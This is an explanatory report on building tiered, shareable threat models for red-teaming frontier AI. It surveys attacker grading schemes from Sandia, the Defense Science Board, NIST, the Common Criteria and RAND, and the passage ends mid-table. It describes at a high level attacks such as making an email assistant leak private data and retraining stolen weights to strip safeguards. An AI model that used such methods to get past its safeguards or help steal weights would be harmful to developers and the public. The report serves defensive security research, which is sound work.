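# Tiered and Shareable Threat Models for Red-Teaming Frontier AI Systems

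## What a threat model does in a red-team exercise

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it with its owner's permission. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024), the US military formally used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s, when the red team played the Soviet Union and the blue team played the United States. Computer security borrowed the idea, and the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, now use it too.

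Definitions of red-teaming differ in whether they include an attacker. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a red team as a group that emulates "a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities" against an organisation's defences. The 2023 US executive order on AI described red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The order mentioned adversarial methods but no particular adversary, so a team could satisfy its definition without deciding whom to emulate.

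A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, what they start with, what they can do and which system they face. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives two examples drawn from real exercises. In one, an AI assistant can read and send a company's email, and attackers who know something about the assistant try to make it hand over private data. In the other, a general chatbot gives wrong legal advice to ordinary users, who act on it and are fined, though nobody attacked the system. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft's red team, also allows for cases without an attacker. It breaks each case into a system, an actor, the actor's methods, a weakness and an impact, and the actor may be a scammer or an innocent user.

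When the actor means harm, the part of the threat model that describes them is called the adversary profile. It describes the actor by properties, such as "five people with a year, a modest budget and good knowledge of cloud computing", rather than naming a particular gang or intelligence service. Each property that an author grades separately, such as money, time or domain knowledge, is an attribute. A tier is a grade on an ordered scale, either of whole attackers or of one attribute. For example, the research organisation RAND has a five-step scale of attacks on AI laboratories, from attacks by amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

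A safeguard is a protection meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Examples include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, and using a monitoring system to find and ban abusive users.

### Three different tests

People use "red-teaming" for several different kinds of test. Suppose a developer worries that its new model has enough knowledge of biology to help someone planning an outbreak. In a capability evaluation, testers find out whether the model has that knowledge. In safeguard red-teaming, they pose as users and try to get the harmful help out of the deployed model despite its protections. In security red-teaming, they try to steal the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), take the developer's research secrets or sabotage its computing work.

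The result of one test can affect whether another matters. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a small model with only rudimentary knowledge of a dangerous field may need no testing for that risk at all, so a capability evaluation can make a safeguard test unnecessary. Theft can also make a safeguard test irrelevant, because someone who holds the weights can retrain the model. A little retraining is generally enough to break its safeguards, as Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) note in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, a position paper from Scale AI. A laboratory with excellent safeguards but a weak network is therefore still exposed to misuse by anyone who steals the weights.

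The tests also differ in how much they depend on an assumed attacker. Testers who only want to know what a model can do have no defender to beat. If they measure uplift, which is how much more an actor can achieve with the model than without it, they need to assume a particular user, because a model may help a novice a great deal and an expert hardly at all. Both kinds of red-teaming assume an attacker from the start.

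Developers have not always distinguished stress-testing a model from open-ended exploration of its abilities. Feffer and colleagues found that some early work that its organisers called red-teaming was closer to exploration. A reader who learns only that a company "red-teamed" a model therefore cannot tell which it did.

### Reading a clean result

A laboratory might commission a security test and publish only that the red team found no way in. Readers could not tell from this whether two testers spent a day on it or ten testers spent three months.

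Counting 65 working days in three months, the small team put in 2 person-days and the large team 650. Suppose the laboratory has one serious weakness, and a tester has a 0.5% chance of finding it on any given day. The chance that a team misses it is 0.995 raised to the number of person-days, which is 99% for the small team and about 4% for the large team. The small team would almost certainly have reported "no way in" whether or not the weakness existed, so its report is close to worthless as evidence. The large team's report is good evidence that the laboratory is secure, at least against attackers of about the same strength.

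The person-day total somewhat overstates what the large team can do, because person-days are not interchangeable. Ten testers who lack a needed skill may never find the flaw, however long they work. The published line omits the testers' skills, their starting access, and how their resources compare with a real attacker's. A team with an employee's login can skip weeks of work that an outsider would have to do, and a real attacker may have fifty people and three years.

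CSET makes a related point, that a red team's tools should match the kind of attacker it is imitating. Its example is a bank that hires people to break into its vault. If the bank fears burglars, it gives the team lockpicks and rope. If it fears a smooth talker who persuades a clerk to open the door, it gives them personnel files, since lockpicks would only make the smooth talker look suspicious. A vault that withstands the burglars has passed a test of its doors and walls, but the bank still doesn't know whether a clerk could be persuaded to open it.

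The same problem affects safeguard testing, where testers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Wang and colleagues imagine a red team that makes one brilliant attempt, succeeds and stops. It reports a success rate of 100%. If it had also made 99 failed attempts, it would report 1%, even though the model would be just as vulnerable.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a published case of this sort. One method of getting past safeguards had a reported success rate of 89% and its rival 31%. The researchers who compared them had in effect credited the first method with a success if any one of 392 responses was harmful, but had given the rival only one response per request. If each try has a chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1%, at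 least one of 392 tries will succeed about 98% of the time. The gap between 89% and 31% may therefore be due more to the number of tries than to the methods themselves.

They propose writing the threat model down as three components before comparing anything: the criteria for success, the distribution of goals the attacker might pursue, and the conditions, which cover the attacker's constraints, resources and information. Two success rates are worth comparing only if these components make them estimates of comparable quantities and the testing measures those quantities properly. Stating the same components would also fix the invented laboratory's one-line report.

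### Red-teaming without an attacker

As of 2024, real exercises did not meet that standard very often, as far as outsiders could see. Feffer and colleagues looked at six public cases, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers. All of this work was called red-teaming, but they found no consensus on what an adversary can do. Some researchers assumed an attacker who can only type requests, while others assumed one who can corrupt the training data or run heavy computations against the model. Effort also varied widely. Crowdsourced testers spent roughly 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two companies reported red-teaming for six or seven months before release.

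*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compares AI red-teaming with cyber red-teaming. Drawing on an earlier review, it examines 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which a cyber red team and its host normally agree on scope, rules and threat model. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. The paper criticizes AI red teams for focusing on the model and ignoring easier routes to the same end. A team may work hard to extract information that anyone could find with a web search, or speculate about attackers without checking what real ones do. The paper recommends an explicit threat model, "with as much specificity as possible", and adversary profiles that the team keeps up to date from intelligence about actual attackers.

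Wang and colleagues reach much the same conclusion from machine-learning research. They want each study to state what its attacker wants and why, how much computing power the attacker has, and whether the attacker can keep querying the model or will be banned by the company after the first dozen attempts. A study that allows unlimited, undisguised queries to a commercial model assumes that the company can't notice them.

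These sources overlap. Feffer, Sinha and Heidari co-wrote both the 2024 survey and the 2025 comparison. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) also calls generative-AI red-teaming fragmented, but it is summarising two earlier literature reviews. All of them rest on published work, and Feffer and colleagues concede that companies may do more than they disclose. The criticism is therefore well founded for the public literature and a reasonable suspicion for private practice. It also does not fit every recent paper. *GPT-Red* (2026), on an automated red-teaming system, states which inputs its simulated attacker may alter and limits how many times it may query the target.

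### What open-ended probing finds

A reasonable objection to using threat models this way is that testers who look only for what a profile predicts will miss whatever its author failed to imagine, which will be a lot with a technology this new. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red-teaming, describes the main aim of existing practice as covering a system's whole "harm surface", which is nearly the opposite of concentrating on one attacker. Critics of the cybersecurity approach also argue that AI differs in kind from ordinary software, and that borrowed procedures could impose the wrong structure while the field is still changing fast.

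Some evidence supports the reply. Feffer and colleagues report that in all six of their cases, red-teaming brought out harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe exploring harms that had no benchmark yet, such as using a persuasive model to run voice scams. Even Wang and colleagues, who want realistic threat models, tell red teams to look beyond a product's written safety rules, because nobody can write a rule against a threat that does not exist yet.

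Open instructions do not guarantee a wide search when testers have little time and an incentive to find something. In one case that Feffer and colleagues studied, testers who were short of time kept returning to the same area of risk because harmful answers were easy to get there. They may have left harder areas untested.

Open-ended probing is better for discovering kinds of failure, while testing against a specified attacker is better for supporting a safety claim or comparing two systems. If a tester gets a model to produce something dangerous, then the model can produce it, whoever the tester was and whatever the instructions were. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from their measurement requirements. A failure to find anything is harder to interpret, because a claim that a system resists attack is always about some attacker with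 some amount of time. A developer can use both approaches in sequence. Some organisations in the 2024 survey used early rounds to choose which risks to examine in later ones, and Sinha and colleagues allow speculative threat models so long as they stay comprehensive and grounded in reality.

### Three demands on a shared threat model

A laboratory could write a good threat model for itself and lock it in a drawer. Its own tests would improve, but nobody outside could compare them with another laboratory's, and every government or testing firm would have to start again from nothing. For the most demanding security tests this is roughly the present state of affairs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda that the company Irregular wrote with RAND and others, finds that no standard specifications for elite red-teaming, fitted to different attackers and usable at any organisation, yet exist.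 (Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* credits more than 20 experts from laboratories, industry, government and academia with informing it.)

A threat model meant to be shared has to be generic enough for other people to reuse, precise enough to constrain a test, and safe to pass on. These requirements are easy to meet separately but harder to meet together.

The more precise a threat model is, the harder it is to reuse. "A sophisticated attacker" applies to every laboratory but rules out nothing, so a one-day test by two people would satisfy it. A description of one company's network, staff and suppliers would tightly constrain a test but would be useless to other companies. *AI Security Priorities* describes a similar problem with specifications. Vague guidance lets an organisation give its red team too few resources and still claim that it complied, while overly rigid requirements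 may lead some organisations to reject the document.

Precision conflicts with safety because the most precise account of an attack is a set of instructions for it. Microsoft's scheme has a slot for the procedure, the steps needed to reproduce the attack, which would be useful to both a red team and a criminal. Sinha and colleagues recommend profiles that draw on fresh intelligence, but the more exactly a profile describes what defenders have seen, the more it may reveal about where they were looking.

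Reusable descriptions are often safer to share, because making a description more general usually removes the dangerous particulars. But Wang and colleagues observe that a flaw in one product sometimes rests on a general principle that makes many other products vulnerable too. A description of that principle would be highly reusable and very dangerous to circulate.

Some of the tension eases when an author separates what the attacker has from what the attacker does. "Ten people, three months and an ordinary employee's login" is precise and applies to any laboratory, but it doesn't give a reader enough detail to repeat an attack. Feffer and colleagues similarly suggest that the cost of red-teaming seems relatively safe to publish, although none of their six cases gave a complete figure. The attack method is still difficult to handle because the people who run a test need more detail about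 it than the public does. A threat model may therefore need several layers, each written for different readers.

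## How older security fields grade attackers

Power companies, armed forces and certifiers of security products had to describe their attackers before AI laboratories did. Most of the scales they built grade attackers by their means, methods or intentions. One well-known method instead grades the attack by what someone would need to carry it out.

### Sandia's unnamed attackers

The US government classified most of its detailed information about the strongest attackers, so the companies that ran the power grid could not use it. To get round this, Duggan, Thomas and colleagues at Sandia, a US national laboratory, proposed a scale of eight threat levels without group names in *Categorizing Threat* (2007). An analyst with a security clearance would match a known group to a level and tell the utility only the level, much as nuclear regulators give plants a "design basis threat" to defend against.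 The utility could then work out which attacks a group at that level could mount. Leaving out names also avoided the assumptions that press coverage attaches to famous groups.

Each level is a set of seven grades. The commitment grades describe how willing the attacker is:

- Intensity is how much the attacker will risk. At High the group accepts any consequence, including deaths. At Medium it accepts prison but usually not deaths, and at Low it accepts neither.
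- Stealth is how well the group can keep its goal, structure and operations secret.
- Time is how long it can spend preparing an attack.

The resource grades describe what the attacker can do:

- Technical personnel covers only the people who build and deploy the weapons. An organisation with a thousand members may have only fifty.
- Knowledge has separate grades for cyber and "kinetic" (physical) skills. High means expert skill and the ability to run a research programme.
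- Access is the ability to get a group member into a restricted system, for example through a privileged employee, by blackmail or by breaking into a network.

The full matrix runs from Level 1, the most dangerous, to Level 8.

| Level | Time | Intensity | Stealth | Technical personnel | Access | Cyber knowledge | Kinetic knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Years to decades | High | High | Hundreds | High | High | High |
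| 2 | Years to decades | High | High | Tens of tens | Medium | Medium | High |
| 3 | Months to years | High | High | Tens of tens | Medium | High | Medium |
| 4 | Weeks to months | Medium | High | Tens | Medium | High | Medium |
| 5 | Weeks to months | High | Medium | Tens | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 6 | Weeks to months | Medium | Medium | Ones | Low | Medium | Medium |
| 7 | Months to years | Medium | Medium | Tens | Low | Low | Low |
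| 8 | Days to weeks | Low | Low | Ones | Low | Low | Low |

"Tens of tens" means several small teams that communicate little with each other. The grades allow 3,888 combinations, and the matrix keeps eight of them as levels. An attacker who fits none exactly goes into the most similar level.

The table has no grade for money. Duggan and colleagues call money a "multiplier" that can raise other grades but does not set the level, because the value of a currency changes and is hard to translate into capability. They add that buying outside help can make a group easier to detect, so money may lower its stealth. The knowledge grade also excludes any skill the group buys. A rich but ignorant group that hires excellent contractors would therefore score Low on knowledge, which seems a serious gap if defenders expect attackers to rent their tools.

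Sandia's own red-teamers adopted the scale. According to Sandia National Laboratories' slides *Red Team Metrics* (2008), their older models listed types of attacker, such as hackers, organised crime and foreign intelligence, while their newer models used threat levels instead.

### Known flaws, new flaws and planted flaws

A task force advising the US Department of Defense graded attackers mainly by where they get the weaknesses they exploit. The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*, published in 2013, sets out six tiers:

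- Tier I attackers run malicious code that other people wrote, against known flaws.
- Tier II attackers can write their own tools, but still for publicly known flaws.
- Tier III attackers find and use flaws that nobody else knows about.
- Tier IV attackers do the same in larger, well-funded teams, either criminal or state.
- Tier V attackers are states that create flaws, for example by tampering with a product during design, manufacture or delivery.
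- Tier VI attackers are states that combine all this with spies, bribery and physical access, and can run many such operations at once.

The task force's example of the top of the scale is a Soviet operation that the United States called Gunman. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen doctored IBM typewriters reached the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad. A replacement part inside each one transmitted nearly every keystroke to a listening post nearby. Patching known flaws would not have helped, because the Soviets had added a new one. The Americans learned of the operation only through a tip from an allied service, and even then about 25 engineers working six days a week needed X-rays to find the device.

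Unlike Sandia, the task force attaches a nominal investment to each tier, and it describes the top two as able to spend billions of dollars and years of work. It also sets out a different response for each pair of tiers. Well-run defences can stop Tiers I and II. Fixing known flaws is not enough against Tiers III and IV, so the defender must also plan for the consequences of a break-in. The task force considers full defence against Tiers V and VI impossible and recommends deterring them.

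The boundary between the lowest and middle groups is unclear. In its summary, the task force describes Tiers I and II together as attackers who mainly use known flaws. In the chapter that defines the tiers, it puts people who rely on others for their malicious code in the lowest group and people who can write their own tools in the middle group. A Tier II attacker who writes a tool for a known flaw therefore fits the lowest group according to the summary and the middle group according to the chapter.

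### Scoring capability, intent and targeting separately

NIST's 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* uses separate scales for what an attacker can do, what the attacker wants, and how closely the attacker is focused on a particular organisation. Each scale has five grades, from Very Low to Very High, and the guide has no overall scale for ranking attackers.

On the capability scale, a Very Low attacker has very limited expertise, resources and opportunities, while a Very High one is very sophisticated and well resourced, and can sustain several coordinated attacks. On the intent scale, an attacker at the lowest grade wants to deface or disrupt a system and doesn't care about being caught, while one at the highest wants to cripple or destroy an organisation's core work. On the targeting scale, a Low attacker picks easy victims within a class of valuable organisations, while a Very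 High one persistently studies a single organisation, including particular employees and suppliers.

NIST scores capability, intent and targeting separately, which preserves information that a ranking by skill would lose. Suppose a former employee with modest skills is obsessed with ruining one company, while a skilled gang scans the internet for anyone with money. The employee might score Low on capability and Very High on intent and targeting, while the gang might score High on capability and Low on the other two. Ranking them by skill alone would put the gang first, but the company may have more to fear from the employee. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, uses the same headings in its Cyber Prep framework and divides capability into resources, skill, knowledge and opportunity.

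NIST's capability grade still mixes several things, so a highly skilled attacker with no money, or a rich one with no skill, has no obvious place on it. The intent scale has a similar problem because it also grades how much attackers care about hiding their methods. Attackers in the two lowest grades don't care, those at High care a lot, and those at Very High care only if exposure would stop them from finishing. An attacker who wants to destroy a core system but is determined never to reveal a technique would fit one grade by aim and another by caution.

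NIST also gives a number range for each grade. Very Low is 0 to 4, Low is 5 to 20, Moderate is 21 to 79, High is 80 to 95 and Very High is 96 to 100. Moderate covers more than half the scale, so attackers scored 22 and 78 get the same grade even though attackers scored 79 and 80 get different ones. NIST presents all of these scales as examples for organisations to adapt, so the numbers are better treated as rough labels than as measurements.

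### What an attack costs

The Common Criteria are an international standard for certifying the security of products. Evaluators look for weaknesses in a product and estimate the "attack potential" needed to exploit each one. Under the standard's evaluation methodology, *CEM:2022* (2022), they assign points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment that the attack requires. The total gives a rating such as Moderate or High.

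Suppose a company sells a locked box that stores encryption keys, and an evaluator finds a way to extract a key. This example uses invented points to keep the arithmetic simple, and the official values are in an annex to the methodology. Each factor gets 0 to 4 points. A total of 6 to 10 is Moderate, and 11 to 15 is High.

| Factor | What the attack needs at first | Points | After someone publishes a guide | Points |
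|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Six weeks | 3 | Two weeks | 2 |
| Expertise | An electronics specialist | 3 | A competent technician | 1 |
| Knowledge of the product | Confidential design documents | 2 | Public information | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | A box that anyone can buy | 1 | A box that anyone can buy | 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised laboratory tools | 2 | Specialised laboratory tools | 2 |
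| Total | High | 11 | Moderate | 6 |

The rating matters because a product only has to resist attackers up to a stated level. If the company wants a certificate for resistance to Moderate attack potential, the evaluator need not look for attacks that require more. The box fails because the second version of the attack requires only Moderate potential. If only the first version worked, the box could still pass, and the evaluator would report the attack as a "residual vulnerability" because it requires High potential.

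The box is the same in both columns. Common Criteria evaluators are told to search public sources because readily available information and tools may substantially increase what a given attacker can do. A certificate therefore reflects the attacks and tools available at the time of the evaluation.

The official points are meant to be adapted for some technologies. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, has its own final table for one class of hardware and a separate factor for access to sample devices. A liaison statement by the Common Criteria Users Forum (CCUF, 2026) refers to an ISO/IEC document on applying attack potential to deep learning. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) is a new edition of the part of the general standards that covers assurance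 requirements, so a laboratory that borrows the method should check which edition its table comes from.

### A budget and a price

Attackers and attacks can be graded on the same scale, so that someone can carry out an attack if their grade is at least as high as the attack's. The Common Criteria do this directly, using "attack potential" to describe both what an attack requires and what an attacker possesses.

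The budget is more useful before a red-team exercise, because the organiser has to decide how many people to hire and for how long, and can't estimate the effort needed for attacks that nobody has found yet. A budget is also easier to share with another organisation, since it describes no particular weakness.

After the exercise, it is more useful to rate the effort the attack required than the strength of the attacker being imitated. Suppose ten testers have three months to imitate a strong attacker, and on the second day one of them gets in with a tool from the internet. Rating the effort would show that almost anyone could have done this, whereas reporting only that a strong attacker can break in would be true but would badly understate the problem. Whoever rates the attack should also state whether the rating includes finding the flaw or only exploiting it. In the locked box example,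 the second attack took much less effort than the first because of the guide.

The Defense Science Board gives several reasons why it is risky to infer an attacker's tier from an attack. Strong attackers use the simplest method that will work, partly to hide among weaker ones. States may lend advanced methods to criminal proxies, and low-tier attackers can reuse sophisticated tools once someone else has exposed them.

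Duggan and colleagues made this kind of inference when they tested their matrix on real cases. In 2007 attackers flooded the websites of Estonia's government, banks and newspapers with traffic over at least two months. Duggan and colleagues judged that such an attacker would be at Level 1, 2 or 3, partly because the attacks lasted so long and hit so many well-protected targets. But many of the attacks came from ordinary computers, helped by anonymous instructions on Russian-language websites, so a crowd of much weaker attackers following those instructions could have caused the same disruption. They concede that their analysis assumes a single organisation and would need redoing if there were several.

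### Whether resources rise together

A single ladder is simplest to use when an attacker who is stronger in one respect is at least as strong in every other. Money, people, time and skill probably tend to go together, since a rich state can hire experts and wait. The question is how often an attacker has a lot of one but little of another.

Duggan and colleagues are inconsistent about whether their attributes are independent. They define the attributes so that none depends on another, and they report that a separate Sandia team studying attacks on cargo shipments found the attributes to be independent. But they also write that groups with more technical personnel will "necessarily" have greater intensity, knowledge and access.

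Their table contradicts the second claim. At three of the seven steps between adjacent levels, the supposedly more dangerous attacker, which has the lower number, is weaker in something. Level 2 has less cyber knowledge than Level 3, and Level 4 has less intensity than Level 5. Level 6 has less time and fewer technical people than Level 7, though it has more knowledge and the same intensity and access.

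If a red team imitating a Level 4 attacker breaks in by using expert cyber skills, that does not show that a Level 2 attacker could do the same, because Level 2 has only medium cyber knowledge. Level 2 has more people and far more time, and may find another way in, but the test has not shown that. The physical skills that help to put Level 2 above Level 3 may also count for little against a laboratory whose most valuable assets are files on servers.

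The Defense Science Board's tiers handle this better because they are cumulative. A Tier VI attacker can use Tier II methods and will usually try them first, so a break-in by Tier II methods shows that attackers at every higher tier could get in too. The task force found that US military red teams "invariably" got into the Defense Department's networks with Tier I and II methods, and concluded that a sophisticated adversary could do even worse damage. If the same red teams had failed, the task force would have learned nothing about Tiers III to VI.

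Even a cumulative ladder leaves out what the attacker wants. No single ranking of the former employee and the gang suits every defender. A single ladder is enough to decide how strong a red team should be, but the threat model must specify the team's targets separately.

### Whether points can be added

Adding up the scores assumes that strengths and weaknesses offset each other, and the total doesn't show which ingredient is scarce. On the invented scale, an attack that needs a secret known to three employees might score 4 for knowledge and 0 for everything else. Its total of 4 is below Moderate, the same as for an attack that needs a little of everything. But nobody can carry it out without help from one of those employees, however much time and money they have.

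Adding scores makes sense if the factors are unrelated and each point represents a tenfold drop in the number of attackers who meet the requirement. If one would-be attacker in ten has the right specialist and one in ten has the right laboratory, each factor scores 1, for a total of 2. One attacker in a hundred (10²) has both, so the total is correct.

Now suppose that every group with the specialist also has the laboratory. One attacker in ten can carry out the attack, so the right total is 1, and adding the points makes the attack look ten times rarer than it is. On this reading, a sum is accurate when resources are unrelated, and a ladder is accurate when attackers with more of one resource also have more of the others. Real attackers probably fall between these two cases, so both methods are approximations. An exercise report can avoid much of this problem by listing the separate factors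 alongside the total, as Common Criteria evaluators must do for the vulnerabilities they report.

### Whether raters would agree

Someone who shares a grade with another organisation assumes that both would grade the attacker the same way. The documents behind these scales offer little evidence that they would.

Duggan and colleagues describe their attributes as measurable, but say they set up the matrix using professional judgment rather than quantitative data. Besides the cargo study, they tested it on three sets of real events, matching the type of attack in each to a band of two or three levels. They do not describe having separate people grade the same case.

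Careful raters would disagree on some easily constructed cases, even though Duggan and colleagues say they spaced the levels so that no attacker would be equally similar to two adjacent ones. For example, a pair of moderately determined and secretive novices with a week to prepare matches Level 7 on five of the seven grades and also matches Level 8 on five of them. A rater who counts matches gets a tie, but one who counts how many steps apart the other grades are gets Level 8.

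One of Duggan and colleagues' real cases leaves similar room for judgment. Joseph Konopka, who called himself "Dr. Chaos", sabotaged power and communication equipment in the United States and recruited followers through a chat room. They suggest Level 6 for Konopka himself, which implies one or a few technical people. Another rater might count the followers and choose a different level.

Wide grades can make raters appear to agree more than they do. If one rater scores an attacker at 25 on NIST's scale and another scores the same attacker at 75, both will report "Moderate". The Common Criteria require evaluators to document their tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them and get an equivalent result. This helps, but a second evaluator could reproduce an attack and still disagree about whether it took a "specialist".

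Some of the criticism comes from people who build or use these methods. CCUF reports that its members have struggled significantly to apply the 2022 edition of the Common Criteria, partly because they must also consult 263 pages of corrections and interpretations. Mateski, Trevino and colleagues at Sandia returned to the problem in 2012 and observed that threats are much easier to list than to describe, and much easier to describe than to measure. They thought the problem was tractable, but they were still only proposing to study how people without a deep background in threat analysis used their measurement system, and they left a comparison with experts to later work.

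## The tiers now used for frontier AI

People who work on AI security have a common scale, published by RAND in 2024, for attacks on a laboratory, but developers have none for misuse of a model through its normal interface. Some developers describe the people they worry about in their own words, and others don't describe them at all.

### Five grades of attack

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) grades attacks by "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior people at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. Each grade describes roughly the strongest operation in it. The budget given for each grade covers only the operation itself, so the table has a separate column for what the attackers already have when they start.

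| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Expertise | Head start | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Some limited professional experience in security | None | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers attacking at random |
| OC2 | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Broadly capable in security | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professionals, and capable groups on low-priority jobs |
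| OC3, outsiders | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million | Experienced security professionals | Major attack infrastructure | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies |
| OC3, insiders | Far fewer resources than the outsiders | Not specified | Far fewer resources than the outsiders | Less than the outsiders | Access to sensitive systems | Disgruntled employees |
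| OC4 | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | Experience in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | Years ahead of the public state of the art | Infrastructure and access built up over decades, plus state powers | The few highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

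RAND grades operations rather than organisations. An experienced hacker who launches the same attack against thousands of companies is running an OC1 operation, but might join an OC3 operation a month later. The most cyber-capable states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. A laboratory worried about a particular state therefore still has to judge how much that state wants its weights.

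The grades are cumulative, like the Defense Science Board's tiers. RAND admits that putting real attackers on one scale is a simplification, because they vary in funding, skill, numbers, access and infrastructure. It tells readers to pick the grade that fits best and adjust for the differences.

The OC4 budget understates a state's resources because the state has already paid for much of what it uses. RAND notes that states build attack tools and infrastructure once and use them many times, so one more operation costs them far less than it would cost a newcomer. This is why OC4 looks less well funded per person than the weaker OC3. An OC4 operation has $10 million for 100 people over a year, or $100,000 each, which would barely cover the wages of skilled staff. An OC3 team of ten that spends $1 million in four months has the equivalent of $300,000 per person per year. Someone who hired 100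 capable people for $10 million would have OC4's headcount and budget but lack its infrastructure and legal cover.

OC3 is unusual because it covers two very different attackers: a group of ten professionals with money and tools but no initial access, and a disgruntled researcher who already has access but few other resources. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a comparable investment, although the defences only partly overlap. It ranks other attackers mostly by their resources. If a laboratory reports that it passed a test "at OC3", readers need to know whether the testers started outside the network or with an employee's login.

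### Security levels

RAND pairs each grade of attack with a security level. A laboratory at SL1 can probably stop OC1 operations, one at SL2 can probably stop most OC2 operations, and so on up to SL5.

To work out what each security level would require, the researchers listed 38 ways of getting closer to a model's weights, from stolen passwords to armed break-ins. They asked experts to rate how feasible each one was for each grade of operation, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). If a route scored above 1 for a grade, the matching security level included defences against it. Eight routes scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5, so a laboratory worried only about criminals could leave out defences against them. The researchers then revised the lists in further rounds with the experts.

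The levels are cumulative. At SL2 a laboratory keeps its weights only on servers, guards its data centres and pays outsiders to review its security. SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest remaining risks for a laboratory at that level. At SL3 the laboratory adds a programme against insider threats and lets staff use the weights only through software that makes copying harder. At SL4 it isolates the stored weights and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave.

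RAND also makes weaker claims about the higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, but an SL4 system can likely thwart only "most" standard operations by leading institutions, and for SL5 RAND says only that someone could plausibly claim this. The word "most" matters when an attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose a laboratory stops 90% of OC4 operations, and a state makes ten independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, so a laboratory could meet the definition of SL4 and still probably lose its weights to a persistent state.

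The evidence is also thinner for the highest tiers, and the experts agreed much less about what OC4 and OC5 operations can do than about OC1 to OC3. RAND suspects that its estimates for the strongest attackers are too low, because the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. It describes its lists of defences as a starting point for security teams, not a complete standard or a compliance regime.

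### Changes since 2024

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the 2024 definitions of the five grades unchanged and uses them to set five levels of protection for a laboratory's research secrets, such as a new training technique. It calls these levels ISL1 to ISL5 and renames the original levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5.

A frontier model's weights can fill terabytes, but an employee can reveal a research idea in conversation, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add six routes of attack specific to research secrets. These include reading over someone's shoulder, coaxing ideas out of staff and learning them from former employees. The team's experts judged several routes feasible even for OC1 attackers, mostly because the defender had made a mistake such as exposing a password. A laboratory therefore can't assume its secrets are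 safe from low-tier attackers. It also doesn't need the same security level for everything, and might aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its research ideas.

Others are trying to turn the top level, SL5, into something a laboratory could build. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* takes its name and its assumed attacker from RAND's report and sets requirements for AI data centres. An essay by contributors to the RAND report, written for the US think tank IFP, proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

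In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), "security level 3" means controls that generally match the aims of RAND's SL3, but the company does not commit to RAND's list of measures. Two laboratories could therefore both claim SL3 with quite different defences. Testing both against an OC3 team would be one way to compare them.

### How developers describe people who misuse models

Most large developers have published a policy on severe risks, in which they promise to add safeguards if a model becomes able to help a certain kind of person do a certain kind of harm. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) looked at the twelve developers with such policies as of 21 April 2026. Zhang copied out every description of the person in passages about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.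 The table paraphrases part of what Zhang found.

| Developer and policy date | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, February 2025 | Someone who is not a subject expert | A moderately skilled actor, for example with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive operations |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees; for novel weapons, moderately resourced teams with expert backing | No description |
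| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Low to medium resourced actors | Well-resourced state actors |
| Magic, July 2024 | A non-expert or an expert | A talented attacker at computer science undergraduate level, with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Meta, April 2026 | Several kinds, from small cells of low-skilled actors to a group with extensive resources | No attacker, but a measure in expert working time |
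| Microsoft, February 2025 | A medium-skilled actor, for example with a science or engineering education; an expert with a relevant PhD | From a low-skilled actor to a well-resourced expert |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background; an expert | "Unilateral actors" |
| Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia, 2024–2025 | No description | No description |

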